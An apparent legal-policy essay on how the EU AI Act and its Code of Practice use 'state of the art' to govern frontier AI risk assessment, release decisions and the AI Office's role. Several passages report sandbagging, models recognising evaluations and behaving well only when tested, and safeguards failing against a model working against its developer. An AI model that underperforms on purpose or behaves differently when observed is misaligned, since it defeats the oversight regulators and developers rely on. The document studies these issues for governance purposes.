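# State of the art as the legal standard for assessing and reducing frontier AI risk

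## What a state-of-the-art standard is and why frontier AI strains it

A state-of-the-art standard is a legal rule that ties a firm's duty to the current level of technology in its field rather than to a fixed number. A fixed rule might set a maximum noise level for a drill, while a state-of-the-art rule requires the maker to use protective measures as good as the field currently offers, without specifying them. The European Union uses the phrase in its laws on machinery, medical devices, data protection and network security. The EU AI Act extends it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, on which companies build chatbots, coding tools and autonomous software agents.

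Lawmakers tie rules to the state of the art because technology changes faster than statutes do. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) gives this reason in *Implementing the "state of the art"*. In *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, the legal scholar Sandra Schmitz notes that EU security laws leave the phrase undefined. She reads the omission as deliberate, since a rule that named a specific level of technology would soon be out of date. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a firm must consider the state of the art when it designs its data processing and again while the processing runs. A measure that was adequate at launch can therefore become inadequate even if the law stays the same.

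A state-of-the-art standard creates uncertainty. According to a policy brief from the think tank interface, regulators must choose between rules so specific that they become obsolete before they take effect and rules so vague that companies are unsure what compliance looks like.

### Three benchmarks behind one phrase

Part of the uncertainty comes from the phrase "state of the art", which can mean the common practice of an industry, the best method a firm can obtain, or the latest scientific knowledge. These can differ widely.

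Suppose a company makes industrial paper cutters, whose blades can take off a finger. Most makers fit a hinged guard, which operators sometimes prop open. Two makers charge modestly more for cutters with a light curtain, which stops the blade when a hand breaks one of its beams. A university group has shown that a hand can slip between the beams at certain angles. The group has built a camera system that catches those cases in the laboratory, but nobody can manufacture it yet.

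If the law means common practice, the hinged guard is enough. If it means the best available method, the company must fit the light curtain, even if most of its rivals do not. If it means the latest scientific knowledge, the company must deal with the gap between the beams, even though no one sells a device for it. If it cannot, it may be unable to sell the cutter lawfully.

European guidance on machinery uses the best available method as its benchmark. According to KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, the guidance counts a solution as state of the art if it is generally on the market and uses the most effective technical means at a cost that is reasonable given the price of such machines and the seriousness of the harm. Makers need not adopt solutions that are still in development, so the camera system would not yet be required. German courts rank the same three benchmarks and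 use "state of the art" only for the middle one.

American usage is looser. Spradley (1983), in *Defensive Use of State of the Art Evidence in Strict Products Liability*, counted at least six meanings in court opinions and legal writing, including industry custom, the sum of existing technical knowledge, and what is economically feasible. Boyd and Ingberman (1995), in *Should 'State of the Art' Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?*, found that the defence's effect on safety depends on whether courts define state of the art by customary practice or by technological advancement. If custom is the test, a cutter company gains no legal protection from fitting the light curtain before its rivals do.

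A protective measure usually passes through all three stages. Schmitz cites a scheme from the German IT security association TeleTrust in which a measure starts as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, turns into accepted practice as it spreads, and then drops out of use. This progression requires time for products to prove themselves and for practitioners to converge, and frontier AI allows little of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that the field notably lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its safety practices sometimes conflict with established risk management. Because there are so few frontier developers, "industry custom" may amount to what a handful of companies did last quarter. A safety test that one laboratory published three months ago may be both the latest science and the best method available.

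### Duty of method and duty of result

A duty of method requires a firm to use certain means, such as the best available tests, while a duty of result requires it to reach a certain outcome, such as an acceptable level of risk. The cutter company could fit the best light curtain on the market, test it by the best protocol, and still sell a machine that injures one operator in a thousand. It would have met its duty of method, but if the law also requires the risk to be acceptable, and one injury per thousand operators is too many, it would have failed its duty of result.

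Many statutes combine the two without clearly explaining how they fit together. The EU's 2016 directive on network security, which Schmitz analyses, required operators to ensure security "appropriate to the risk posed", while "having regard to the state of the art". On one reading, the operator owes appropriate security even if current tools can't deliver it, and the state of the art only guides the choice of tools. On another, the operator owes only as much security as current tools can deliver. The readings differ only where the best tools can't provide appropriate security, which may be rare enough in ordinary network security that nobody has to choose between them.

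The AI Act has a similar structure. Article 55, as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which is a duty of method. It also requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, roughly the large-scale risks specific to such models, but does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to a duty of result because it requires a developer that finds the risks unacceptable to restrict or forgo deployment, as described in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

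Engineers who properly apply safety methods to a paper cutter can normally tell whether they worked, because they can measure how fast the blade stops and count the injuries. The developer of a frontier model, however, can run every test the field recommends and still not know whether the risk is acceptable.

### What a developer can offer as evidence

Developers increasingly set out their reasons for a release as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories, according to how capable a model each can be used for. The first three are that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, and that the model behaves well although it could do great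 harm. The fourth, deference, relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers that the system is safe, so it needs another argument for trusting the advisers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) covers similar ground in terms of means, opportunity and motive.

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities to cause the harm. The developer supports the claim by setting the model tasks that the harm would require, such as sabotaging code without detection or copying itself to an outside server, and recording that it cannot do them. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued in this way that one of the company's models could not reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection. The argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to work out what the model is inclined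 to do.

A safety argument from lack of means also holds only for a time, and Delaney and colleagues expect this kind of argument to be the most likely to erode. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the length of task AI agents can carry out on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, if a harmful plan requires working eight times as long as today's model can sustain, agents would reach that length after three doublings, or about 21 months. Better tools or further training of the same model can shorten that time. Test results can also understate what a model can do. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would trigger restrictions, a behaviour known as sandbagging, so a failed task does not reliably show inability.

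Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still begins its argument on misalignment with a capability claim, though a narrower and more hedged one, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

Safeguards are the barriers around the model: monitoring, limits on what it may access, and filters that block dangerous requests. A developer tests them by having people or other models attack them. This can produce good evidence, which Delaney and colleagues consider strongest when developers repeat the attacks regularly. But they call controls alone a fragile defence against a powerful model that works against its developer, because controls fail in ways nobody foresaw. Some harms also get past safeguards by their nature. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, notes that a filter can catch a single bad message in a psychologically sensitive conversation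 but not damage that builds up over many sessions.

The remaining claim, the alignment claim, is that a capable model will not act against the legitimate intentions of its developers or users. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), this requires showing that the system will not, on its own initiative, pursue courses of action that could lead to egregious harm, "despite being able to do so". *Alignment Plausibility* describes this as the form of argument the field is currently least equipped to make.

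Frontier AI risk is hard to assess partly because researchers cannot yet read a model's goals off its internal workings. Bengio and colleagues judge current techniques for explaining model outputs unreliable, and conclude that computer scientists cannot provide robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Developers therefore depend heavily on observing what the model does, which provides only limited assurance. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, developers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean tests would put the rate below roughly 3 in 10,000, which still leaves room for about 300 failures over a million real tasks. That may be tolerable for minor errors, but it is far too many for an action that could do catastrophic harm on a single occasion.

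Even this bound holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. It may not if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining thousand tests then provide information about real use, and the bound rises tenfold, to 3,000 failures per million tasks. In practice the developer does not know which thousand they are. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in one of its models was significant and not always verbalised, so reading the model's written reasoning does not reliably identify the informative tests. In July, Anthropic researchers who had deliberately picked test runs in which a model did not mention being tested wrote that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

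### The evidence gap

An evidence gap is a period in which the best available methods can show neither that a model's risk is acceptable nor that it is unacceptable. One can open when models become too capable for developers to argue that they are unable to cause serious harm, but no one can yet support a claim that they are aligned. Developers then have to rely on safeguards more than the evidence for those safeguards justifies. Evidence gaps can also concern misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

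A clean test result from a model that recognises tests is weak evidence of safety and no evidence of danger. Neither the developer nor a regulator who wanted to block the release could prove their case. Much therefore depends on whether the developer must prove that the model is safe or the regulator must prove that it is unsafe.

Developers also cannot claim that loss of control, in which an AI system comes to operate outside anyone's control, was unforeseeable. Spradley distinguishes unknowable risks, which nobody could have anticipated, from undiscoverable ones, where the hazard is well known but no test can find it in the particular product. Loss of control is undiscoverable, because developers discuss it in their own safety documents but cannot reliably test for it.

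### A standing example

Suppose a developer has just finished a frontier model so capable that the developer can no longer convincingly argue it is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. The developer runs the best published tests for loss of control. It places the model in staged situations where the model appears able to misbehave unobserved, checks its internal activity for signs of deception, and reviews logs of its use inside the company. The developer finds nothing alarming, but knows that the model can often tell tests from real use.

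When competitors have already released similar models, a developer can argue that its own release would add little to existing risk. Delaney and colleagues accept a similar comparison for a company's internal use of a model, which they say should pose no meaningfully greater marginal risk than publicly available systems. But if every developer measures itself against the others, none has to justify the level of risk they share. Commercial pressure also discourages caution because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

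Instead of releasing the model to everyone, the developer could delay, which gives researchers time to build better tests, though no one can promise when those will arrive. It could also restrict release to a few vetted customers with narrow permissions, much as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave its model Mythos Preview only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Restricting release limits the damage a bad model could do and produces some evidence from real use, but it does not establish that the model is aligned.

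This developer has probably done enough to meet a standard of common practice, and its testing also meets a standard based on the best available method. A standard based on the latest scientific knowledge is harder to meet, because that knowledge includes the finding that tests of this kind can mislead. If the law imposes a duty of result, nobody can say whether the developer has met it.

How the law should treat this developer depends on who sets the standard, and on whether meeting it permits release when no available method can show that the model is safe. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) observes that neither the AI Act nor its Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify as state of the art, how to settle competing claims, or when to update expectations. Developers know the most about the tests, but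 they also have the most to gain from a lenient standard. Schmitz makes the same point about industry associations that write their own security standards.

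## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: what the text requires

In the European Union, the developer in the standing example would fall under the AI Act. The Act's closest category to frontier models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations). It calls a company the "provider" of such a model if the company develops the model and puts it on the EU market.

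In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of that part of the Code wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

### Article 55 and its single mention of the state of the art

The main duties are in Article 55(1), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Point (a), quoted earlier, requires providers to evaluate models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It is the only point that mentions the state of the art. Point (b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Points (c) and (d) require them to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

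Point (b) resembles a duty of result but does not specify the result a provider must achieve. The state of the art qualifies only the duty to evaluate, so a provider whose model turns out to be dangerous cannot meet point (b) merely by showing that its tests were the best available. But because point (b) sets no level of safety, a provider that cut a risk by a tenth would have mitigated it in the ordinary sense of the word. To find that this was too little, a court would have to look elsewhere, for instance to the Act's general aim of ensuring a high level of protection for health and safety.

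The word "standardised" in point (a) can be hard to reconcile with the state of the art. A protocol usually becomes standardised after many people have used it and agreed on how to run it, and by then researchers may have found something better. The newest tests for loss of control are often experiments by a single laboratory. A provider is safest running both established protocols and new experiments, because the first alone could miss the forefront and the second alone could fall short on standardisation.

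Article 8, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices, refers instead to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The amended Article 25 uses the same words for the technical help that suppliers must give the makers of high-risk systems. "Generally acknowledged" suggests that a method counts only once the field has accepted it, which brings the standard closer to common practice. Article 55 has no such qualifier, so a provider may have to use a method that most of its competitors have not yet adopted. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because the Act defines neither phrase and legislators negotiated the rules on general-purpose models later than those on high-risk systems.

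Every official language version of an EU law is equally authentic, so translations can affect its interpretation. The German version of the 2026 amendments, *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), uses the term *Stand der Technik* for "state-of-the-art measures". This term refers to the middle of three technical standards in German law. If a court gave Article 55 the same meaning, providers would have to use the best methods available in practice, but not do everything that the latest science had shown to be necessary.

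### The Code's legal status

Article 55(2) allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. If a provider meets one, authorities presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

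The relevant part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is its Safety and Security chapter. The chapter's chairs call it a voluntary tool. Its first stated objective is to guide providers in demonstrating compliance, but adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company could therefore follow every measure in the Code and still breach Article 55. Departing from the Code does not in itself break the law if a company never signed it, but the company must explain how it complies by other means.

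The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments do not alter Article 55, but they change the procedure for codes. The new Article 56(6) removes the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a formal legal measure, and instead requires the Commission to assess whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish its assessment. The reason given in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, is that codes "have limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved code of practice", and a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate presumably now qualifies.

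### Best practice, state of the art and "appropriate"

The Code's glossary ranks methods by how advanced they are. Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. State of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The Code also mentions "more innovative" methods that go beyond the state of the art, but does not describe them.

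Suppose every frontier developer checks for sabotage by giving its model a fixed set of coding tasks and looking for planted flaws. One laboratory then publishes a better test, which hides the tasks among copies of real work so that the model is less likely to distinguish them from that work. A university group is trying to detect sabotage directly from the model's internal activity and has promising but preliminary results. The fixed tasks are best practice, the disguised tasks are state of the art, and the university's method may be one of the more innovative ones. A provider that must use "at least state-of-the-art" tests cannot rely on the fixed tasks alone, even if all its rivals do.

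This sets a higher standard than the European machinery guidance, which exempts solutions still in development. The difference matters less for tests than for hardware, because a frontier developer can often run a new test soon after its inventors publish the details.

Read literally, the definition leaves no state of the art to meet if every provider has adopted the disguised tasks and nobody has invented anything better. The tasks are then best practice, and the state of the art is defined as something that "goes beyond" best practice. But providers that have signed the Code (signatories) accept in one of its recitals that they should interpret its measures in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. On that reading, the forefront in such a case is the best existing method.

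The Code requires the state of the art for most steps that measure or analyse risk, but generally requires only "appropriate" measures for reducing it.

| Step | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, the provider's overall policy for managing risk | State of the art when created, and at least that at every update |
| Model evaluations, including techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities | At least state of the art |
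| Risk modelling, which traces how a harm could come about | At least state of the art |
| Risk estimation, which covers probability and severity | At least state of the art |
| Techniques for testing whether safeguards work | At least state of the art |
| Safety mitigations, such as filters, monitoring and limits on access | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust against attack |
| Monitoring after release | Appropriate |

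The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The term therefore concerns whether a measure achieves its purpose and does not specify how advanced it must be. Even the best filter in the world could be inappropriate if attackers can bypass it in an afternoon. The definition does not support reading the Code as requiring the best methods for assessing risk but allowing weaker ones for reducing it.

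Recital (a) of the Code narrows the difference further, because signatories recognise in it that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A provider whose model is plainly too weak to cause serious harm can therefore use simpler safeguards. A provider that lacks the evidence to rule out the risk conclusively cannot use this exception. The word "often" allows for other exceptions, and recitals guide the interpretation of duties without creating them. Still, a provider without that evidence would struggle to defend safeguards below the state of the art, particularly as the Code requires it to record why it chose any best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method it relies on.

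The standard can also change after a model is released. Signatories must update their safety report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation. If someone publishes a test showing that last year's evaluations could not detect a certain kind of deception, a provider may have to reassess a model that millions of people already use. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions.

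### When the best tests are not valid tests

Signatories to the Code must ensure that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, so using the newest test does not by itself satisfy the Code's rules on evaluation. Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test setting. External validity means that they are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside it. Reproducibility means that other researchers could obtain consistent results under the same conditions.

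External validity is the harder requirement to meet when a model can recognise tests. For internal validity, the Code's glossary requires results to be only "as accurate as scientifically possible" in the test setting, but its definition of external validity has no such limit. On a strict reading, a provider could run the best tests in the world and still not meet the Code's standard for evaluations if the model behaves differently when observed, because the results would not predict its behaviour in real use.

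The glossary also allows a more lenient reading, under which a provider could comply by stating candidly how its tests fall short. A provider may demonstrate external validity by, for example, documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions, and the diversity of the environments used. This seems the better reading, because the strict one could put every provider of a test-aware model in breach, however careful it was. But the provider must still take any weakness it documents into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For example, if it reports that its model can tell tests from real use, that is a reason to doubt the test results.

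The Code's definition of deception includes cases where a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of such deception during tests, for instance by fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools. They must also give their evaluation teams adequate time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days. They must normally bring in independent evaluators. A signatory that searches early and finds nobody qualified may proceed without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty.

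### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Commitment 3 of the Code covers risk analysis, including testing. In a separate step under Commitment 4, the acceptance determination, the provider decides whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

The provider first defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger described by what a model can do. One tier might start where a model can do a day's skilled work without supervision, and a higher tier where it can run a research project for a month. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. A provider may use other criteria for some risks, but it must use tiers for the four that the Code specifically names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

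Because tiers must refer to capabilities, they work best while an inability argument still holds. As long as measurements show that a model has not crossed a tier's line, the provider has a fairly clear reason to consider the risk acceptable. Once the model has crossed it, the tier shows only that stronger safeguards are due, not whether they will be enough. The provider may add measures of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, but evaluation awareness makes these measures unreliable.

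Next, the provider must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and must justify why this use ensures that the risks are acceptable. A provider that writes "we will release if our tests find nothing alarming" has stated its rule, but must also justify why following that rule keeps the risks acceptable.

The provider then applies its criteria with a safety margin, which must account for possible changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include capabilities that improve after the assessment, evaluations that failed to draw out everything the model could do, the track record of similar assessments, and safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off.

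The margin can matter a great deal. Suppose a provider decides that a certain harmful but not catastrophic action is acceptable if it occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the model never takes it in 10,000 independent tests. By the rule given earlier, the provider can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is well within the limit. But if only the tests that the model does not recognise as tests count, the provider needs about 3,000 of those to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises more than about 70 percent of the 10,000 tests, too few remain to show that it meets the provider's own criterion.

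The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not fix its size. A provider may also express its risk estimate without numbers, as a qualitative score such as "moderate" or a combination such as unlikely but high-impact. This is realistic, since nobody can put a credible figure on the probability that a new model will escape human control, but it makes the margin hard to check. An auditor can verify that a bridge will hold three times its expected load, but it is unclear what it would mean to leave a margin below "moderate".

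Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing the model, making it available on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have not, or if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must take measures to make them acceptable before going ahead. These measures can include adding safeguards and, where necessary, withholding the model, restricting access to it or recalling it. Signatories must then repeat the assessment.

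Under Measure 4.2, a provider must hold back if it has not determined that the risks are acceptable, whether because it found them unacceptable or because it lacks the evidence to tell. Clean results from unreliable tests are therefore not enough to permit release, as they would be if the rule barred release only when a provider had found the risks unacceptable.

Recital (g) supports the same conclusion, though more weakly than its title suggests. In it, signatories recognise the role of the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. They consider it especially relevant to risks where the available data do not yet permit a complete assessment. That describes the evidence gap well, but the only specific consequence stated in the recital is that providers should extrapolate current trends when identifying risks.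 It contains no rule that a model must stay off the market if nobody can show it is safe. The recital is mainly useful for supporting a strict reading of Measure 4.2 where the meaning is in doubt.

A provider that goes ahead must report its reasons to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also explain how the provider reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced it. A provider that argues that its model is not capable of causing the harm would have to state, for example, the level of capability at which that argument would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the time the model reaches the market, so the provider does not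 need the AI Office's permission first.

### Whether the best available testing excuses a release

Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation. If science offers no way to establish whether a model is aligned, a provider might argue that it has complied by using every available method, because the law cannot fairly require the impossible.

This argument has some basis in the Act, since Article 55(1)(b) does not specify how far a provider must reduce the risk. Signatories also recognise in recital (f) of the Code that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and in recital (c) that risk assessment should be proportionate. A regulator that treated every remaining doubt as grounds for a ban could stop all progress at the frontier, including safety research that depends on studying capable models.

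A provider that can't show its model to be acceptably safe can still comply with the Code by withholding the model or restricting access until the remaining risk is acceptable. State-of-the-art testing satisfies the rules on testing, but it does not by itself entitle a signatory to release a model, because Measure 4.2 separately requires the remaining risk to be acceptable.

The 2026 amendments address method and result more explicitly than Article 55 does. The revised Article 4 requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI but does not require them to guarantee any particular level. A&O Shearman describes this as an obligation of means. The amendments also ban certain AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, unless the system has adequate safeguards. According to a recital of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards are adequate if they align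 with state-of-the-art measures and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so state-of-the-art safeguards that fail to do this would not be adequate. Neither provision governs Article 55, and a developer can count forbidden images far more easily than it can detect hidden intentions. The amendments do show that EU legislators can expressly limit a duty to effort when they intend to, and can require good methods and good results together.

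A more serious objection is that the provider decides what is acceptable. It defines the tiers, chooses the margin, assesses the evidence and makes the determination. The glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, but it does not define "acceptable". A provider could adopt a criterion under which loss-of-control risk is acceptable if state-of-the-art tests reveal no sign of misalignment. The duty of result would then be reduced to the duty of method, and the rule would be circular because a model would count as safe enough to release if its provider accepted it.

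The usual reply is that the AI Office sees the criteria providers write. Providers must give it their full safety framework within five business days of confirming the framework, and they must justify both the criteria and the eventual decision. The circular criterion above gives no reason to think that a lack of alarming results makes the risk acceptable when the model can recognise tests. The AI Office could therefore reject the justification as incomplete without having to prove the model dangerous.

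This reply works better against bad arguments than against lenient thresholds. A supervisor can point out that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence. The supervisor has less basis for objecting if a provider openly states that it considers a 1 percent chance of disaster acceptable in exchange for the model's benefits, since the Code contains no number or ranking of harms that contradicts this. The provider would have to defend the figure as a value judgement, and the text doesn't establish whose values should prevail.

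In 2023 the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino identified a similar problem in the Commission's draft rules for high-risk systems. The draft required providers to reduce residual risk, the risk that remains after all required measures, as far as possible in light of the state of the art. They judged this test unworkable and thought it would not achieve proportionate regulation or trustworthy AI. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which relied on reasonableness and on weighing costs against benefits. They argued that such judgements depend partly on values and so need public legitimacy, including through detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected.

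The argument about legitimacy was made for high-risk systems, but it applies at least as strongly to frontier models, whose risks fall on people who never chose to use them. The Code requires little by that standard. A provider must describe in its framework whether outside actors, including governments, have any influence on its decisions to proceed, and if so through what process, but it may answer that they have none. The Code also encourages providers to consult experts and civil society, but it lets the company that stands to profit from the release make the final decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

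### The rules applied to the standing example

If the developer in the standing example has signed the Code, its testing probably meets most of the duties of method. The developer would still need to bring in qualified outside evaluators and document that the model can often distinguish tests from real use.

Loss of control is one of the four named risks, so the developer must have capability tiers for it. This model is now too capable for the developer to argue convincingly that it could not cause a loss of control. The developer must instead show that its safeguards, or its evidence of alignment, make the risk acceptable with a margin for error. Clean results on tests that the model may have recognised as tests are not enough on their own. Unless the developer has strong independent evidence that its safeguards would work against a model trying to defeat them, it cannot honestly determine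 that an unrestricted release is acceptable, and Measure 4.2 then requires it to hold back from that release.

Under the Code, a developer can rarely justify lighter treatment of its model by pointing to a competitor's. The Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, but the developer must know the reference model in detail, and it would rarely know a rival's model that well. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A developer at the frontier will usually fail this condition because its new model is more capable than any available reference model. The Code also has no general marginal-risk clause, which would let a developer relax its safeguards because others have released comparably risky models.

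Restricted release is more promising, and the Code lists limiting access to vetted users among its examples of safety mitigations. The developer must still determine that the risk of this narrower use is acceptable, because giving the model to a few customers may count as making it available on the market, and Measure 4.2 also covers the developer's own use. The developer has a better chance of reaching that conclusion, since twenty closely monitored customers without access to critical systems give a misaligned model fewer opportunities to cause harm than millions of users do. Keeping the model entirely in-house also raises the question of whether the risk is acceptable, especially if the developer uses it to write code or train its successors.

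Measure 4.2 does not bind a developer that has not signed the Code, so its position is less certain. It may offer the Commission other means of complying with Article 55. It could argue that state-of-the-art evaluation together with reasonable safeguards amounts to mitigation under point (b), and the binding text of the article does not plainly rule this out. The Commission could answthat a company which cannot tell whether a risk remains unacceptable has not shown that its means are adequate. The clearest rule against releasing a model in an evidence gap is therefore in the Code, which is voluntary.

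Even a signatory acting in good faith can reach the wrong conclusion. Its researchers may find the safeguards more convincing than outsiders would, and may overestimate the safety margin when facing a commercial deadline. The company would then release the model and submit its justification at about the same time, so the AI Office would have to decide whether to challenge a judgement the company had already acted on.

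## Who decides what is state of the art: the AI Office's first year

The AI Act requires frontier developers to test their models with state-of-the-art methods, but neither the Act nor the Code names anyone to judge which methods qualify. Suppose one laboratory considers its new sabotage test the best in the field, while a university group has evidence that models can recognise it as a test. A developer makes the first judgement when it chooses a test. The AI Office may later disagree, and the EU courts can review any fine it imposes. But developers, the AI Office and the courts have no agreed way to weigh the laboratory's claim against the university group's evidence.

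Eder and colleagues, who pointed out this gap, also proposed a way to close it in a memo published in spring 2026 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a think tank. Under their proposal, scholars, civil society and independent experts would examine claims about safety methods, and the AI Office would announce the result as the state of the art.

### Moving the judgement from companies to experts

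The Code's wording makes the state of the art a higher standard than best practice, which consists of the methods that providers themselves accept. Eder and colleagues argue in their memo that the higher standard would add nothing if providers' acceptance also determined the state of the art. They conclude that the wider expert community has to validate a method before it counts as state of the art.

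*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford survey, gives some indication of provider acceptance. For most of the measures it covered, it found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies. Such a count can help establish best practice, but it can't show that a practice is at the forefront, since five companies may all rely on the same outdated test.

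Under the memo's approach, providers and anyone else can still advance the field if their claims are robust. The memo's examples of validation are peer review, independent reproduction and expert elicitation (structured questioning of specialists). For example, a laboratory that hides its sabotage tasks among copies of real work might ask an outside team to repeat the experiment on another model. If that model also recognises fewer of the disguised tasks as tests, the laboratory has a strong claim.

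The argument from wording is a good one against letting providers decide what is state of the art, but it is weaker support for requiring outsiders to confirm a method first. "Forefront" could be a matter of fact, whether or not outsiders have confirmed it. Suppose a provider privately discovers that the test everyone uses misses a certain kind of deception. The provider would have to act on the discovery at once if the forefront is a matter of fact, but if outsiders must validate it first, the provider could argue that the old test remains the state of the art until they do. The Code's duty to update safety reports limits the harm from such a delay.

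Outside validation also takes time and access. A model may be obsolete before a journal finishes reviewing a paper on how to test it, and researchers usually need the provider's cooperation to study a model that isn't on the market. Expert elicitation is faster, but it provides informed opinion about a test rather than evidence from repeated experiments.

### Three criteria for comparing methods

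Eder and colleagues propose to judge each candidate method by its availability, proportionality and verifiability, and they draw these criteria from EU legal precedent.

A measure is available if providers can feasibly adopt it with existing technology. The memo allows its inventor to withhold some details where full publication would create a security risk or make the method less effective. For example, the questions in a test of bioweapons knowledge might help someone build a weapon, and a published deception test might end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test.

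Proportionality requires a measure to lie on what the memo calls the "optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden". Suppose test A finds 60 percent of planted acts of sabotage in two weeks, test B finds 80 percent in three weeks, and test C finds 70 percent in four. Test C is off the frontier because B finds more in less time. A and B are both on it, since B finds more than A but takes a week longer. The memo's basis for choosing between them is the precautionary principle, which justifies more demanding measures where risks are uncertain or elevated. A provider in an evidence gap would therefore have to run B.

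Verifiability means that independent people can check the claims made for a method. The developer must document the method openly and, if the claims rest on experiments, produce results that others can reproduce. Partial disclosure makes this hard, because nobody can reproduce a test without seeing it. The memo proposes a secure channel through which developers can submit evidence to the AI Office, with wider sharing only where appropriate. Outsiders would then have to trust the Office's reading of evidence they cannot examine.

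### When no available measure is enough

Under the availability criterion, regulators can't demand a test that nobody has invented, so the state of the art can be inadequate. No available test can show that the model in the standing example is aligned, and one that could would count as aspirational. The best of the inadequate tests are then the state of the art, and the developer meets its duty to test by running them. Precaution doesn't change this, because it can only justify choosing the most demanding of the existing tests.

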